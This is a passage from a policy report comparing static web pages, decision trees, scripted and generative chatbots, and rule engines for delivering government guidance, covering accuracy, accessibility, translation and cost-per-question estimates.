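Scripted chatbots have also changed what people do. Sehgal and colleagues cite two recent trials in China, one on pneumococcal vaccination for older adults and one on HIV self-testing, that reported improvements in behaviour such as getting vaccinated or tested. The chatbots were rule-based or hybrid systems, not language models. They had several components and worked inside organised health services, so the services may account for part of the gain. A public body can get such results without generated text, but the trials don't show that scripts work better. In Hou's trial, a generative chatbot also led more parents to book or obtain the HPV vaccine.

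Tessa, an American chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, shows the risk of adding generated text to a tested script. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft compared the scripted version with a waiting list in a randomised trial of 700 women. At three and six months, the women who had used Tessa were less worried about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa to the public, and Cass, which ran the software, later added a generative feature to answer questions. In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The association took the chatbot offline at the end of that month.

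Ordinary diet guides give the same advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Although one user's report can't establish how often Tessa gave such answers, it shows that the trial's results no longer applied to the product, because the researchers had tested different text. A public body that replaces scripted answers with generated ones should test the chatbot again, even if its name and appearance stay the same.

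### What a decision tree leaves out

Pre-written answers can be wrong too, especially when officials simplify the law to write them. The best-studied example is the Interactive Tax Assistant, a decision tree on the website of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It began in 2008 as a tool for telephone staff, who had been giving callers inconsistent answers from printed publications. The IRS concluded that the tool made their answers faster, more accurate and more consistent, and released a public version in 2010. By 2021 it covered 55 topics. Officials said it received more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year.

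*Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) found the assistant accurate on simple matters. In April 2020, for example, it needed only a few questions to tell a taxpayer that the pandemic had moved her filing deadline to July 15. It did worse when the result depended on a legal judgement.

One of their examples is a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. The assistant asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum requirements of his job. He says no, and after a few more questions the assistant tells him the cost is deductible. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, points out a further problem with a similar answer, which ends by noting that employees can no longer deduct education expenses. That note overrides the main answer for anyone with an employer.

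In another example, a student wins a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and help with fundraising. The assistant asks her parents how much of the money is payment for services she must perform. They choose "All", and it tells them the scholarship is taxable. But it never asks whether the university will keep paying if she can't take part. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship that continues in that case isn't taxable.

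Cauble notes that the questions in a decision tree can use everyday words for concepts that lawyers argue about. The tree then applies its rules correctly to an answer the person didn't know enough to give. Better wording can help, but yes-or-no questions can't create a clear test where the law doesn't have one.

Officials may not notice these errors. Blank and Osofsky conducted ten interviews with staff responsible for automated guidance and found that agencies did little evaluation, most of it about ease of use. No federal agency published a record of changes to its tool's questions and answers. A decision tree is at least easier to test than a generative chatbot. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions has at most 1,024 routes, and software can run them all. This test would catch a wrong result on any route, but not a question the designers left out.

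### The tree and the page compared

*Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) compared a decision tree with static pages in a randomised study of 2,191 American adults, each of whom considered one of four tax cases. Some read extracts from an IRS publication, others saw the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions and result, and a third group read an imagined telephone call. The law is unsettled in two of the cases, so Cauble calls the usual reading of those only potentially wrong.

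| Case | Wrong or possibly wrong reading | After the page | After the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raffle winner has her prize sent to a friend | The prize isn't taxable | 43% | 29% |
| An aspiring model gets artificial teeth to improve her looks | The cost is deductible | 47% | 91% |
| A patient has her teeth whitened after chemotherapy | The cost isn't deductible (law unsettled) | 78% | 95% |
| A patient travels on a doctor's advice to escape smoke | The cost isn't deductible (law unsettled) | 77% | 53% |

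The decision tree helped when it played down a detail that didn't apply. The IRS publication tells people to leave a prize out of their income if they refuse it, and many readers thought that giving a friend a fridge they had won counted as refusing it. Fewer people made this mistake with the tree, where that instruction is less prominent.

The decision tree did harm when it left out a detail that mattered. It calls artificial teeth deductible without mentioning the general rule against deducting cosmetic procedures. The publication gives both rules, yet nearly half its readers still got the case wrong. Many reasoned that the specific section on artificial teeth must override the general rule.

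The first two cases, where the law is clear, give a rough idea of the trade-off. The tree reduced errors by 14 percentage points when the omitted or played-down detail was irrelevant and raised them by 44 when it was relevant. If x is the share of users for whom the detail is relevant, the tree causes fewer errors overall when:

14 × (1 − x) > 44 × x

That holds if x is below about 24%. Two cases are too few to make 24% a general rule, and the calculation weights all errors equally. But a decision tree can be the better channel for most people and much worse for those with unusual circumstances.

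Some people also misread the tree's questions. In the travel case, one question asks whether the trip was merely for a change of environment or general health, "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". Answering yes rules out the deduction. Fourteen people answered yes, saw the result that the patient couldn't deduct the trip, and still told Cauble that the patient could. One explained that the answers to the questions had been yes.

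Depending on the group, 53% to 75% of people who misread or may have misread the guidance were very or extremely confident in their reading, almost the same range as for people who read it correctly. The experiment gave everyone the relevant extract, so its results don't include the decision tree's advantage for people who would never have found the page.

### A threshold with an exception

Immigration law provides an example in which every channel can fail. A permanent resident of the United States plans to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative. She also hopes to become a citizen, which generally requires five years of continuous residence. An absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can prove otherwise. She must also have spent at least 30 months of the five years in the country. If this is her only trip, she will have spent 52 of the 60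 months there, so she easily meets the second requirement but may fail the first.

When Blank and Osofsky examined the official page on international travel, it contained the warning, but inside a tab headed "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone leaving for eight months has no reason to open.

Emma, the immigration service's scripted chatbot, did no better. Asked whether permanent residents can leave for eight months, it replied that a trip of less than a year usually doesn't affect permanent resident status. This is true but leaves out citizenship. The user could reach the warning only by following a link about physical presence and then reading the page that opened underneath.

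A decision tree might ask whether any absence lasted more than six months and, if so, tell the applicant that she isn't eligible. It would apply the threshold but omit the exception for applicants who can prove that their residence continued. If the designers added a question about whether she can prove this, she would have to make the legal judgement that an immigration officer makes.

A generative chatbot could retrieve the passage on resident status and repeat Emma's mistake in new words. It could also find the 30-month rule, do the subtraction correctly and wrongly assure her that she will qualify. But if she mentioned that she wanted to apply for citizenship, a good model could connect the two subjects, which a fixed tool can do only if its designer foresaw the combination.

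### A model that picks an approved answer

One hybrid design uses a language model to select a pre-written answer rather than generate one. Officials write the answers and note whom each one applies to. For each question, software finds the few closest answers, and the model returns the number of the one that fits best, or zero if none does. The software then displays the chosen answer word for word.

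The public never sees text the model writes, so the model can't give them an invented rule. It can still choose the wrong answer, as HMRC's scripted assistant sometimes did in testing, or one as narrow as Emma's. A newer model would probably match unusual wording better, but officials would have to measure how often it picks an answer when it should have returned zero. They could reduce the harm by letting the model show two answers or ask a follow-up question from an approved list.

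Pre-written answers require a lot of writing. A few hundred won't cover everything people ask, and each must stay consistent with the website. A public body could instead display passages from its existing pages, which officials have already approved. But a passage can mislead without its heading, as the childcare guide's line about new businesses can.

### A model that gathers facts for a rule engine

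The other hybrid leaves the decision to a rule engine, a program that stores rules as explicit conditions and applies them to a person's facts. Writing official rules in a form that software can apply is known as "rules as code". For the self-employed parent from the childcare example, the process could run like this:

1. Programmers and policy experts write the minimum-income rule for her age group as a condition.
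2. The engine lists the facts it needs, which are her expected income over three months, whether she is self-employed and her expected income over the tax year.
3. The language model takes any of these facts from her message and asks for the rest.
4. The software shows her the completed list, and she corrects any mistakes.
5. The engine applies the condition, and the software displays a result that officials wrote in advance.

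With three-month income as A and income over the tax year as B, the condition is:

passes = (A ≥ £2,643.68) OR (self-employed AND B ≥ £10,574.72)

Her £1,900 fails the first part. She is self-employed and expects £12,000 over the year, so she meets the second part and passes.

Step 2 makes the software ask about self-employment even if she doesn't think to mention it. A well-designed decision tree would do the same, but the hybrid also lets her give the facts in any order and ask what a question means.

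Step 4 is essential because the engine can't correct a bad fact. If the model multiplied her quiet-season income by four, it would record a yearly income of £7,600, and the engine would reject her. The design also doesn't suit rules that call for judgement. A form can't settle whether an immigration officer will accept someone's evidence of continuous residence, so the software should explain the uncertainty and refer the person to a human adviser.

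Somebody also has to turn the law into code correctly. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments in which the Beeck Center at Georgetown University explored whether language models could help. The work ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and covered SNAP and Medicaid, the US health coverage programme for people on low incomes, in seven states.

The first study tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on questions about eligibility, without giving them policy documents. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the replies from 1 to 5. Replies were usually relevant, with average scores between 4.0 and 5.0 depending on the type of question, but much less complete, with averages between 2.0 and 3.1. The lowest completeness score, 2.0, was for questions about all the eligibility criteria at once. The study reports this score as 40%, which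 makes it look better than it is, because the worst possible reply would get 20%. Replies to questions about a specific income scored lowest on whether the information was current and correct for the state.

The other experiments came closer to building a rule engine. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-4o official policy documents and asked it to summarise the rules. In the third, they had it fill in a template with machine-readable rules, such as income limits, and compared the values with ones people had checked by hand. In the fourth, it wrote software to determine eligibility. The models did better with detailed prompts and simple policies. The researchers concluded that complex logic still required policy documents and human oversight.

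ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5, and models have since become far better at writing code. Current ones could probably draft code for many benefit rules quickly. But code can run without errors and still leave out an exception, so someone who knows the law has to check it. The experiments also didn't test a finished tool with applicants, so they can't show whether people would give it the right facts.

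Once the rules are in code, the case for letting the engine decide is strongest where exceptions have their own exceptions. Even frontier models made mistakes with these in the test on UK naturalisation rules, whereas an engine applies them the same way every time, provided the code is right.

Outsiders could help check that, but according to Digital Government Hub, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies publish their full decision trees. Cauble supports the idea but warns that the full tree could confuse some users with branches that don't apply to them. An agency could avoid this by keeping the simple tool for the public and publishing the rules separately for advisers, who are more likely to notice that a question about swimming scholarships is missing.

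## Access for people with limited English, low literacy or disabilities

A static page or chatbot that works well for most people can still shut some out. People using a static page have to find it, read it and pick out the part that applies to them, while people using a chatbot have to put their problem into words and judge whether the reply is complete. Which is easier depends on which of these tasks a person finds harder.

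### People who don't know the official term

A parent who types "help with nursery fees" may not know that the government calls it "free childcare for working parents". A chatbot should help because people can describe what they need instead of naming the scheme. The Government Digital Service wrote in 2024 that testing had shown GOV.UK Chat's "potential" to reduce the burden of navigating the site, but gave no figures.

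Two small studies outside government have compared chatbots with search. *Talk2X* (2025) tested a chatbot that searches a site's content, using a website of research resources. People looking for items there finished their tasks significantly faster with the chatbot than with the site's own search. *Empowering Air Travelers* (2024) compared a chatbot about Canadian air passengers' rights with Google. Users rated their satisfaction with the chatbot at 2.46 out of 3, well above Google, but found the two about equally easy to use.

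Speed and satisfaction don't show whether people reached the right service. A written task gives people some of the vocabulary, so a test that uses one could understate how much a chatbot helps someone who wouldn't know what to type. A better test would describe a situation without official terms and count how many people reached the right service with menus, with search and with a chatbot.

Education may matter less with a chatbot than with a search engine. In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), the experiment where people did worse at checking a news story with ChatGPT than with Google, better-educated people got better results from Google, but education made no such difference with ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that less-educated people gained, because the gap would also close if better-educated people did worse.

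### People who read another language

More than 27 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The commission found some form of translation on 87.1% of the state SNAP websites it sampled, but 52.5% of the county websites had no built-in or machine translation. Where machine translation existed, it was often hard to find and didn't work in every browser. Georgetown CCF's *Language Supports Are an Area for Improvement* (2024) reports that only 26 states offered translations on their online Medicaid portals, and that when downloadable application forms came in another language, it was almost always Spanish.

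Language coverage may not improve soon. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, told the US Commission on Civil Rights in August 2025 that it no longer judged success by the expansion of multilingual services.

A language model can reply in dozens of languages without anyone translating a page, so a chatbot could easily cover more languages than a static FAQ. But the operators of an official chatbot still have to offer those languages. When a reader asked in 2024 about a Welsh version of GOV.UK Chat, its lead designer replied that the team wanted to understand the need, but didn't promise a Welsh version.

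Errors are harder to compare. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations with those from a Microsoft tool. It used 34 sets of discharge instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given patients, divided into 148 sections. Other translators marked both versions without knowing which was which.

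| Sections with an error that could affect care | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation used the word "poetry" instead of "sensation" when describing the changes patients should expect after surgery. Professional translators also made important errors in up to one in five sections.

The Microsoft tool was a dedicated translation system, and newer language models probably do better. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four models from late 2025 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. Models then translated the translations back into English, and software scored how close the meaning was to the original. The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, and did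 about as well in Haitian Creole and Tagalog as in Spanish.

Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same measure. A stiff, word-for-word translation is easy to turn back into the original English, so the models' higher scores don't make them better translators. A similarity score can also stay high when a translation loses the word "not". The eight languages didn't include Somali, the language in which the Microsoft tool did worst. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat Martos's blind marking with the newer models.

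A chatbot selects what to include in an answer as well as translating it. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on 150 yes-or-no questions in May 2025. The chatbots got 95.3% right in English and 93.8% in Chinese, with no clear effect of language. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, gaps between languages narrowed and were no longer statistically significant once the questions matched in meaning.

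But a yes-or-no test can't detect a missing deadline or exception. Omissions caused most of the gap between English and Spanish replies in the US election audit. Questions about diabetes medicines during Ramadan also need fuller answers. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports harmful or guideline-contradicting content in 19 of 138 Arabic answers and 11 of 138 English ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

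Links to sources do less to protect these readers from wrong answers. If a chatbot answers in Somali and links to an English page, a person who reads only Somali can't check the answer against it.

A professionally translated page avoids this problem, but many pages are not translated professionally. Type Investigations (2021), a US newsroom, reported that Virginia's health department had used Google to translate its COVID-19 FAQ into Spanish. For nearly a month, the Spanish page said the vaccine was "not necessary". An error on a static page reaches every reader until someone corrects it, although one correction fixes it for everyone.

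Public bodies can also use AI to translate text that officials have already written. The US National Weather Service worked with a company called LILT to train translation models on the language of weather forecasts. *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025) credits the programme with faster and more accurate translation. US rules require a person to review machine translations of medical documents where accuracy is essential. A hospital can do that before publishing a page, but it can't review every chatbot answer before the patient reads it.

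Some people with limited English may still prefer a chatbot in English. In a very small study of migrant domestic workers, four participants, more than half the group, got relevant replies to short or ungrammatical messages (*Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026)). One participant struggled with the vocabulary of the replies. The chatbot offered emotional support, where a roughly relevant reply may be good enough, but a reply about a benefit has to be exact.

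### Plain language and missing conditions

Chatbots can write simply, but they don't always do so unless asked. In the wrist injury study, the researchers judged the four chatbots' answers not readable enough for patients. Length also depends on the instructions a chatbot is given. In Sehgal's vaccine trial, the default chatbot produced more text than the government pages contained, while the conversational one produced less. CitizenQuery-UK found that models' answers typically contained more claims than the reference answers, which gives weak readers more to get through.

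In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), people understood expert texts significantly better after a model had simplified them with instructions to lose as little information as possible. Without that care, simplifying a text can change its meaning. In an example from *InfoLossQA* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote a finding about the lining of an artery in the arm to say that the exercise studied could improve "arm function", which a reader would take to mean strength or movement.

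Readability scores don't catch this kind of loss. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Here are three ways to state the income rule for the self-employed parent.

| Version | Grade | Keeps the exception? |
|---|---|---|
| You must earn the minimum over three months unless you are self-employed, in which case you may use an average over the tax year. | 10.0 | Yes |
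| You must earn the minimum over three months. | 3.8 | No |
| You must earn the minimum over three months. Are you self-employed? You can use an average over the tax year. | 3.5 | Yes |

The second version is much easier to read than the first but would wrongly turn her away. The third is just as easy and keeps the exception, so simple writing doesn't have to drop conditions. A public body that checks only the reading grade could still approve the second version. An editor can check a page against the rule once, before publication, but a chatbot would need an automatic check of every answer.

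A chatbot also requires people to write, which can be harder than reading for someone with low literacy. Voice input would help them ask the question, and having the chatbot read the answer aloud would help them understand it.

### What a screen reader needs from a chat window

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. It usually works through a page in order, and users jump between headings or search to avoid hearing everything (*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026)). A static page with proper headings suits this well. A chat window is harder to use because its content keeps changing, and a screen reader may not announce a new reply unless the developer has marked that part of the window as a "live region".

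The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for accessible websites. Version 2.1 has three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require AA. Several A and AA requirements matter particularly for chatbots.

| Requirement | What it means in a chat window |
|---|---|
| Status messages | Screen readers can announce updates such as "searching" without moving the user away from the text box |
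| Keyboard use and focus order | People can type, send, open links and close the window without a mouse, in a sensible order |
| Adjustable time limits | With some exceptions, people can turn off, lengthen or extend a limit before the chat times out |
| Language of parts | The code identifies a Spanish passage on an English page, so the screen reader can pronounce it properly |

WCAG also has a criterion on reading level, but only at AAA, its strictest level. A chatbot or a static page can therefore meet the usual legal standard while giving answers that many people can't understand.

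*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes an accessible chat built with a blind co-author. The chat announces when the model is working and reads out each reply as it arrives. Every message has a heading, so users can jump between messages, and a hidden label such as "You said" identifies the speaker. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that many web chatbots fall short of basic accessibility standards because of poor structure or developers' limited awareness.

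In 2024, GOV.UK Chat displayed warnings one at a time on a timer. Screen-reader users and slow readers may need more time than the timer allowed. In describing the design, the Government Digital Service doesn't mention testing it with either group.

### Blind users learned more from documents

An accessible chat window doesn't guarantee that people learn as much from it as from documents. Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Q&A or Document-Based?*, asked 16 screen-reader users to explore two fictional worlds of 25 documents each, one through linked documents and the other through a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with all the documents in its prompt, and the researchers saw no false answers. Afterwards, participants described the world from memory and used what they had learned to advise on a problem in it.

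| Average per person | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Main topics recalled | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Errors in the description | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The chatbot's users made nearly twice as many errors even though the chatbot apparently made none. Participants often didn't know what to ask, or whether they had heard everything on a subject. A list of 25 documents showed them what there was to learn.

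Ten of the 16 participants thought they had learned more with the chatbot, but by the researchers' measures, 11 had learned more from the documents. Participants were about evenly split on which format they preferred.

The study favoured documents in some ways. The researchers made them fully accessible and added raised diagrams that spoke when touched, which few government websites offer. They also tested memory, whereas someone with a benefits question can usually look at the answer again. Nine participants said the chatbot was good for finding a particular fact, which is what many people want from a government website. The results suggest using a chatbot to find a deadline and a well-structured guide to understand a whole benefit. No sighted people took part, so the results don't show whether they would differ.

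There is less evidence on age. Three of Cipriano's participants were 65 or over, and two of them used no generative AI tools, but the researchers didn't report results by age. The Chinese vaccination trial with older adults didn't use a language model and had support from a health service, so it can't show how older people would manage with a generative chatbot on their own.

### The US deadlines

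American state and local governments will have to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for governments serving 50,000 people or more from April 24, 2026 to April 26, 2027, and gave smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, until April 26, 2028. Both dates still stood in late November 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026).

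The department said it had overestimated how quickly governments could comply, given their staff and technology. Disability organisations had opposed any delay, arguing that the original dates were already a compromise. The rule covers websites and apps that a government provides through a contractor, so a city can't avoid it by buying its chatbot from a company.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) sets parallel deadlines for organisations that receive money from the department, which include most hospitals. Those with 15 or more employees have until May 11, 2027, and smaller ones have until May 10, 2028.

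### People whom neither channel reaches

GOV.UK Chat launched in a smartphone app, so it excludes people without a smartphone who could use the website on a library computer. But people who have no device, or who don't feel able to go online, need help to use either one.

Static text has one advantage here, because a public body can print it. Type Investigations points out that health authorities used to hand out leaflets where people gathered, but came to rely more on websites during the pandemic. A relative or adviser can also pass on a page knowing that everyone will read the same text. Chatbot designers can overlook this kind of help. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, DiSalvo and colleagues (2025) used survey data and 16 interviews to study a city's chatbot for local services. They concluded that its design focused on individual tasks and neglected how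 people discuss problems within their communities.

Other people can get online but want a person involved. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, 27 people thought aloud while looking for health information. They wanted to know that a human had helped shape and check the information, and some turned to videos to see who was giving the advice.

For people with limited English, help often comes from a telephone interpreter. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports that local SNAP offices in four states told researchers telephone interpreting usually worked well. But newly arrived groups sometimes had to wait, and Washington state had no interpreter for some Mayan languages. Most staff preferred to use bilingual colleagues, who knew the SNAP rules and could explain them directly.

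## What each channel costs

Help from staff is expensive because every question takes up staff time. A static page costs about the same whether a thousand people read it or a million. A generative chatbot falls in between, since it needs a permanent team and each answer adds a little to the cost.

| Channel | To build | To keep going | Each extra use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | Writing, fact-checking, review | Updates when the rules change | Almost nothing |
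| Decision tree | Questions, rules, results, a test of every route | A new check of the affected routes after each change | Almost nothing |
| Scripted chatbot | Prepared answers, matching software | New answers, and new wordings to match | Very little |
| Generative chatbot | Search index, instructions, guardrails, test questions | Testing, monitoring, security checks, and the source pages | Several runs of a model |

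A chatbot still depends on the web pages, so its cost comes on top of theirs. DSIT's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, lists what the government pays for but gives no total. A language model classifies the question, writes the answer and checks it, so one answer can take three runs of the model. Staff also mark samples of answers by hand, attack the chatbot to find its weaknesses and watch for changes in the supplier's model.

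Much of this work is ongoing. The Government Digital Service tracks six qualities, including accuracy, completeness and consistency, and wants each new version to improve at least one without worsening the others. Even a small change to the instructions can therefore require rerunning all the tests. The team builds Chat in-house, and a minister told Parliament in October 2025 that cost was one of the criteria for choosing a model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

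### Spending on record

New York reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the foundations of the MyCity chatbot, close to the mayor's figure of half a million, but The Markup could not determine what it cost to maintain. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) puts spending on the whole MyCity portal, including its childcare applications, at more than $100 million.

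People asked the chatbot just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. If they used it at that rate for all of its 28 months online, the foundations alone cost about $20 per question.

Canada's Charlie was much cheaper per question because far more people used it. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reported that the tax agency had spent over C$18 million since 2018–19. People asked Charlie more than 18 million questions in nearly six years, so each cost about C$1. Salaries, before employee benefits, came to C$13.67 million and IT consultants to C$3.21 million. About nine-tenths of the money therefore paid for people's time. Most of the money was spent on the scripted version. With a generative version, staff don't have to write each answer, but they still have to test the answers and maintain the source pages.

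### The price of a call and of a web visit

The UK figures come mainly from *Customer service* (2024), a report on HMRC by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. HMRC spent £881 million on customer service in 2022–23. That paid for advisers to answer 20.5 million calls and for handling 22 million items of post, so each call cost far less than the £43 you get by dividing the total by the number of calls.

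A better estimate starts from staff time. HMRC had 21,282 customer service staff, so the budget works out at about £41,400 per person. If each works 1,500 hours a year, which is an assumption, an hour costs £27.60. The average call took 13.8 minutes, including the adviser's notes afterwards:

cost of a call = £27.60 × 13.8 / 60 ≈ £6

This figure is still rough. Counting the time advisers spend waiting for calls would raise it, but the calls a chatbot could replace are probably simpler and shorter than average, which would lower it. Fox News' *Got a question for the IRS?* gives an older American figure of $42 for a 12.5-minute call. That is about $200 an hour, so it must cover much more than the pay of the person answering.

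HMRC had no comparable figure for reading a web page. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had worked out a cost per transaction for only six digital services, and that these costings left out the initial cost of building the systems. The *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) found that a digital transaction in some government services cost almost 20 times less than the alternative. The Government Digital Service's *Digital marches on* (2014) reported that the cost per transaction had fallen a further 10% after inflation. But these figures are old, and they cover transactions such as applications and payments, which cost more to process than a page does to display.

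### Calls avoided and calls abandoned

A chatbot saves the cost of a call only if the person would otherwise have phoned. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) told Parliament that chatbot sessions "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred". It reported 1.1 million sessions between April and August 2025 but no count of calls avoided. Some sessions also lead to a conversation with staff, because the chatbot is the first point of contact for live chat, according to *CRA's online chat services*.

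The total number of calls isn't a reliable measure of Charlie's effect either, because people who can't get through call again. Calls to the agency rose by 30% in 2024–25 while Charlie was running, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, but the agency had also cut its agents by 22%. Its 25 to 32 million calls a year come from only 16 or 17 million callers.

Calls can also fall without anyone getting an answer. When HMRC tried reducing a helpline in the summer of 2023, its advisers dealt with 357,000 calls, down from 864,000, according to the New Statesman (2024). But HMRC had moved some of the work to charities, as organisations that help vulnerable taxpayers told the National Audit Office that their own helplines then received many more calls.

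An agency can easily overstate an assistant's success if it assumes that everyone who didn't ask for a human adviser got their problem solved. Two-thirds of users of HMRC's scripted assistant didn't ask for an adviser, but when auditors tried 53 routine tax queries, they judged that about half would still need one. Some users may have given up.

HMRC also checks whether people call within seven days of using a digital service. In 2023, 97% of its app users did not call any of the five main helplines in that time. The measure is useful but needs a comparison group, because most of those people might not have called anyway.

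An agency could estimate how many calls a chatbot avoids by offering it to a random half of the visitors to its website. Suppose 80 in every 1,000 people without the chatbot call within a week, compared with 70 in every 1,000 who are offered it. If the 1,000 people offered the chatbot received 100 answers from it, it avoided one call for every ten answers. This estimate would also account for any extra calls the chatbot caused, for example by confusing people.

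Internal UK government research suggested that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of routine enquiries, a projection Horton reported when Chat launched. Chat was then receiving about 300 questions a day. HMRC handles about 100,000 calls a day, according to the *State of digital government review*, so even if every question had replaced a call to HMRC, calls would have fallen by only 0.3%.

Avoiding calls doesn't reduce the workload in proportion either. HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but each took 21% longer:

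remaining workload = 0.78 × 1.21 ≈ 0.94

The time spent on calls fell by only 6%. One likely reason is that the simple questions had moved online, leaving advisers with the difficult ones.

### When a chatbot pays for itself

The costs and savings can go into one formula:

annual net benefit = N × (d × c − a − e × h) − F

The inputs below describe an imaginary British chatbot as busy as Charlie. No source gives a measured value for d, e or h, so those three are assumptions.

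| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N, questions answered a year | 3 million | Charlie's 18 million questions over six years |
| d, share of answers that avoid a call | 20% | Assumption |
| c, cost of a call | £6 | The HMRC estimate above |
| a, cost of generating an answer | 5p | Assumption |
| e, share of answers with a harmful error | 1% | Assumption that one in ten of GOV.UK Chat's flawed answers does harm |
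| h, average cost of a harmful error | £50 | Assumption |
| F, fixed cost a year | £1.6 million | Charlie's C$18 million over six years, at an assumed C$1.85 to the pound |

The 5p allows for several model runs. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text. If an answer needs 10,000 tokens of input at £3 per million and 1,000 tokens of output at £15 per million, it costs 4.5p.

With these values, each answer saves £1.20 in calls, costs 5p to generate and causes 50p of harm, for a net benefit of 65p. Three million answers are worth £1.95 million, or £350,000 after the fixed cost. The second column of results below leaves out the harm from errors, on the assumption that the agency bears none of it.

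| Case | Net benefit, counting harm to the public | Effect on the agency's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | +£0.35 million | +£1.85 million |
| Half as many avoided calls (d = 10%) | −£1.45 million | +£0.05 million |
| Twice as many harmful errors (e = 2%) | −£1.15 million | +£1.85 million |
| Both changes | −£2.95 million | +£0.05 million |

The share of avoided calls matters most here. The chatbot breaks even when d is about 18%, so overestimating d slightly would turn the apparent gain into a loss. Errors would matter more than avoided calls if they caused more than £60 of harm on average, which is quite possible when one wrong answer about tax or benefits can cost someone hundreds of pounds. The price of the model hardly matters, since doubling it would add only £150,000 a year.

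A chatbot with few users can't cover the cost of a team. At 300 questions a day, GOV.UK Chat would answer about 110,000 a year, worth roughly £70,000 at 65p each. That is about what HMRC pays two advisers, though the chatbot's use may have grown a lot since the launch.

### Who pays for a mistake

Doubling the errors doesn't change the agency's budget in the table, so an agency that looked only at its own accounts would have no financial reason to fix them. The loss falls on the person who relied on the answer, or sometimes on someone who never used the chatbot, such as the New York waiter whose employer keeps the tips. In practice, the agency does bear some of the costs through complaints and repeat calls. The Canada Revenue Agency can also waive penalties and interest caused by its own incorrect information, on a case-by-case basis.

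Costs and savings can also fall on different parts of government. The Government Digital Service pays for GOV.UK Chat, while HMRC would save money if fewer people rang about tax.

The formula also leaves out some of the public's gains. In 2022–23, HMRC callers spent about 20 minutes waiting for each call that an adviser answered, including time spent on calls they abandoned, and about nine minutes talking. If their time is worth £10 an hour, an avoided call saves the caller nearly £5 and HMRC £6. Adding that £5 raises the starting result from £0.35 million to £3.35 million, and the chatbot would then roughly break even with half as many avoided calls. The formula also leaves out the benefit to people who would never have rung, such as a parent who finds out that she qualifies for free childcare.

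An agency can also lose its savings by cutting staff too early. HMRC reduced the cost of its personal tax operations by £257 million between 2010–11 and 2014–15. But it let too many customer service staff go before its new services were ready, and waiting times tripled, according to the National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers*.

### The same money spent on pages

The imaginary chatbot's £1.6 million a year would pay for about 30 people to improve web pages, assuming each costs £50,000 a year. HMRC's guidance received about 750 million page views in 2022–23. Better pages would avoid as many calls as the chatbot does in the starting case, 600,000 a year, if they prevented one call for every 1,250 views. At £6 a call, they would cover their cost if they prevented one call for every 2,800 views.

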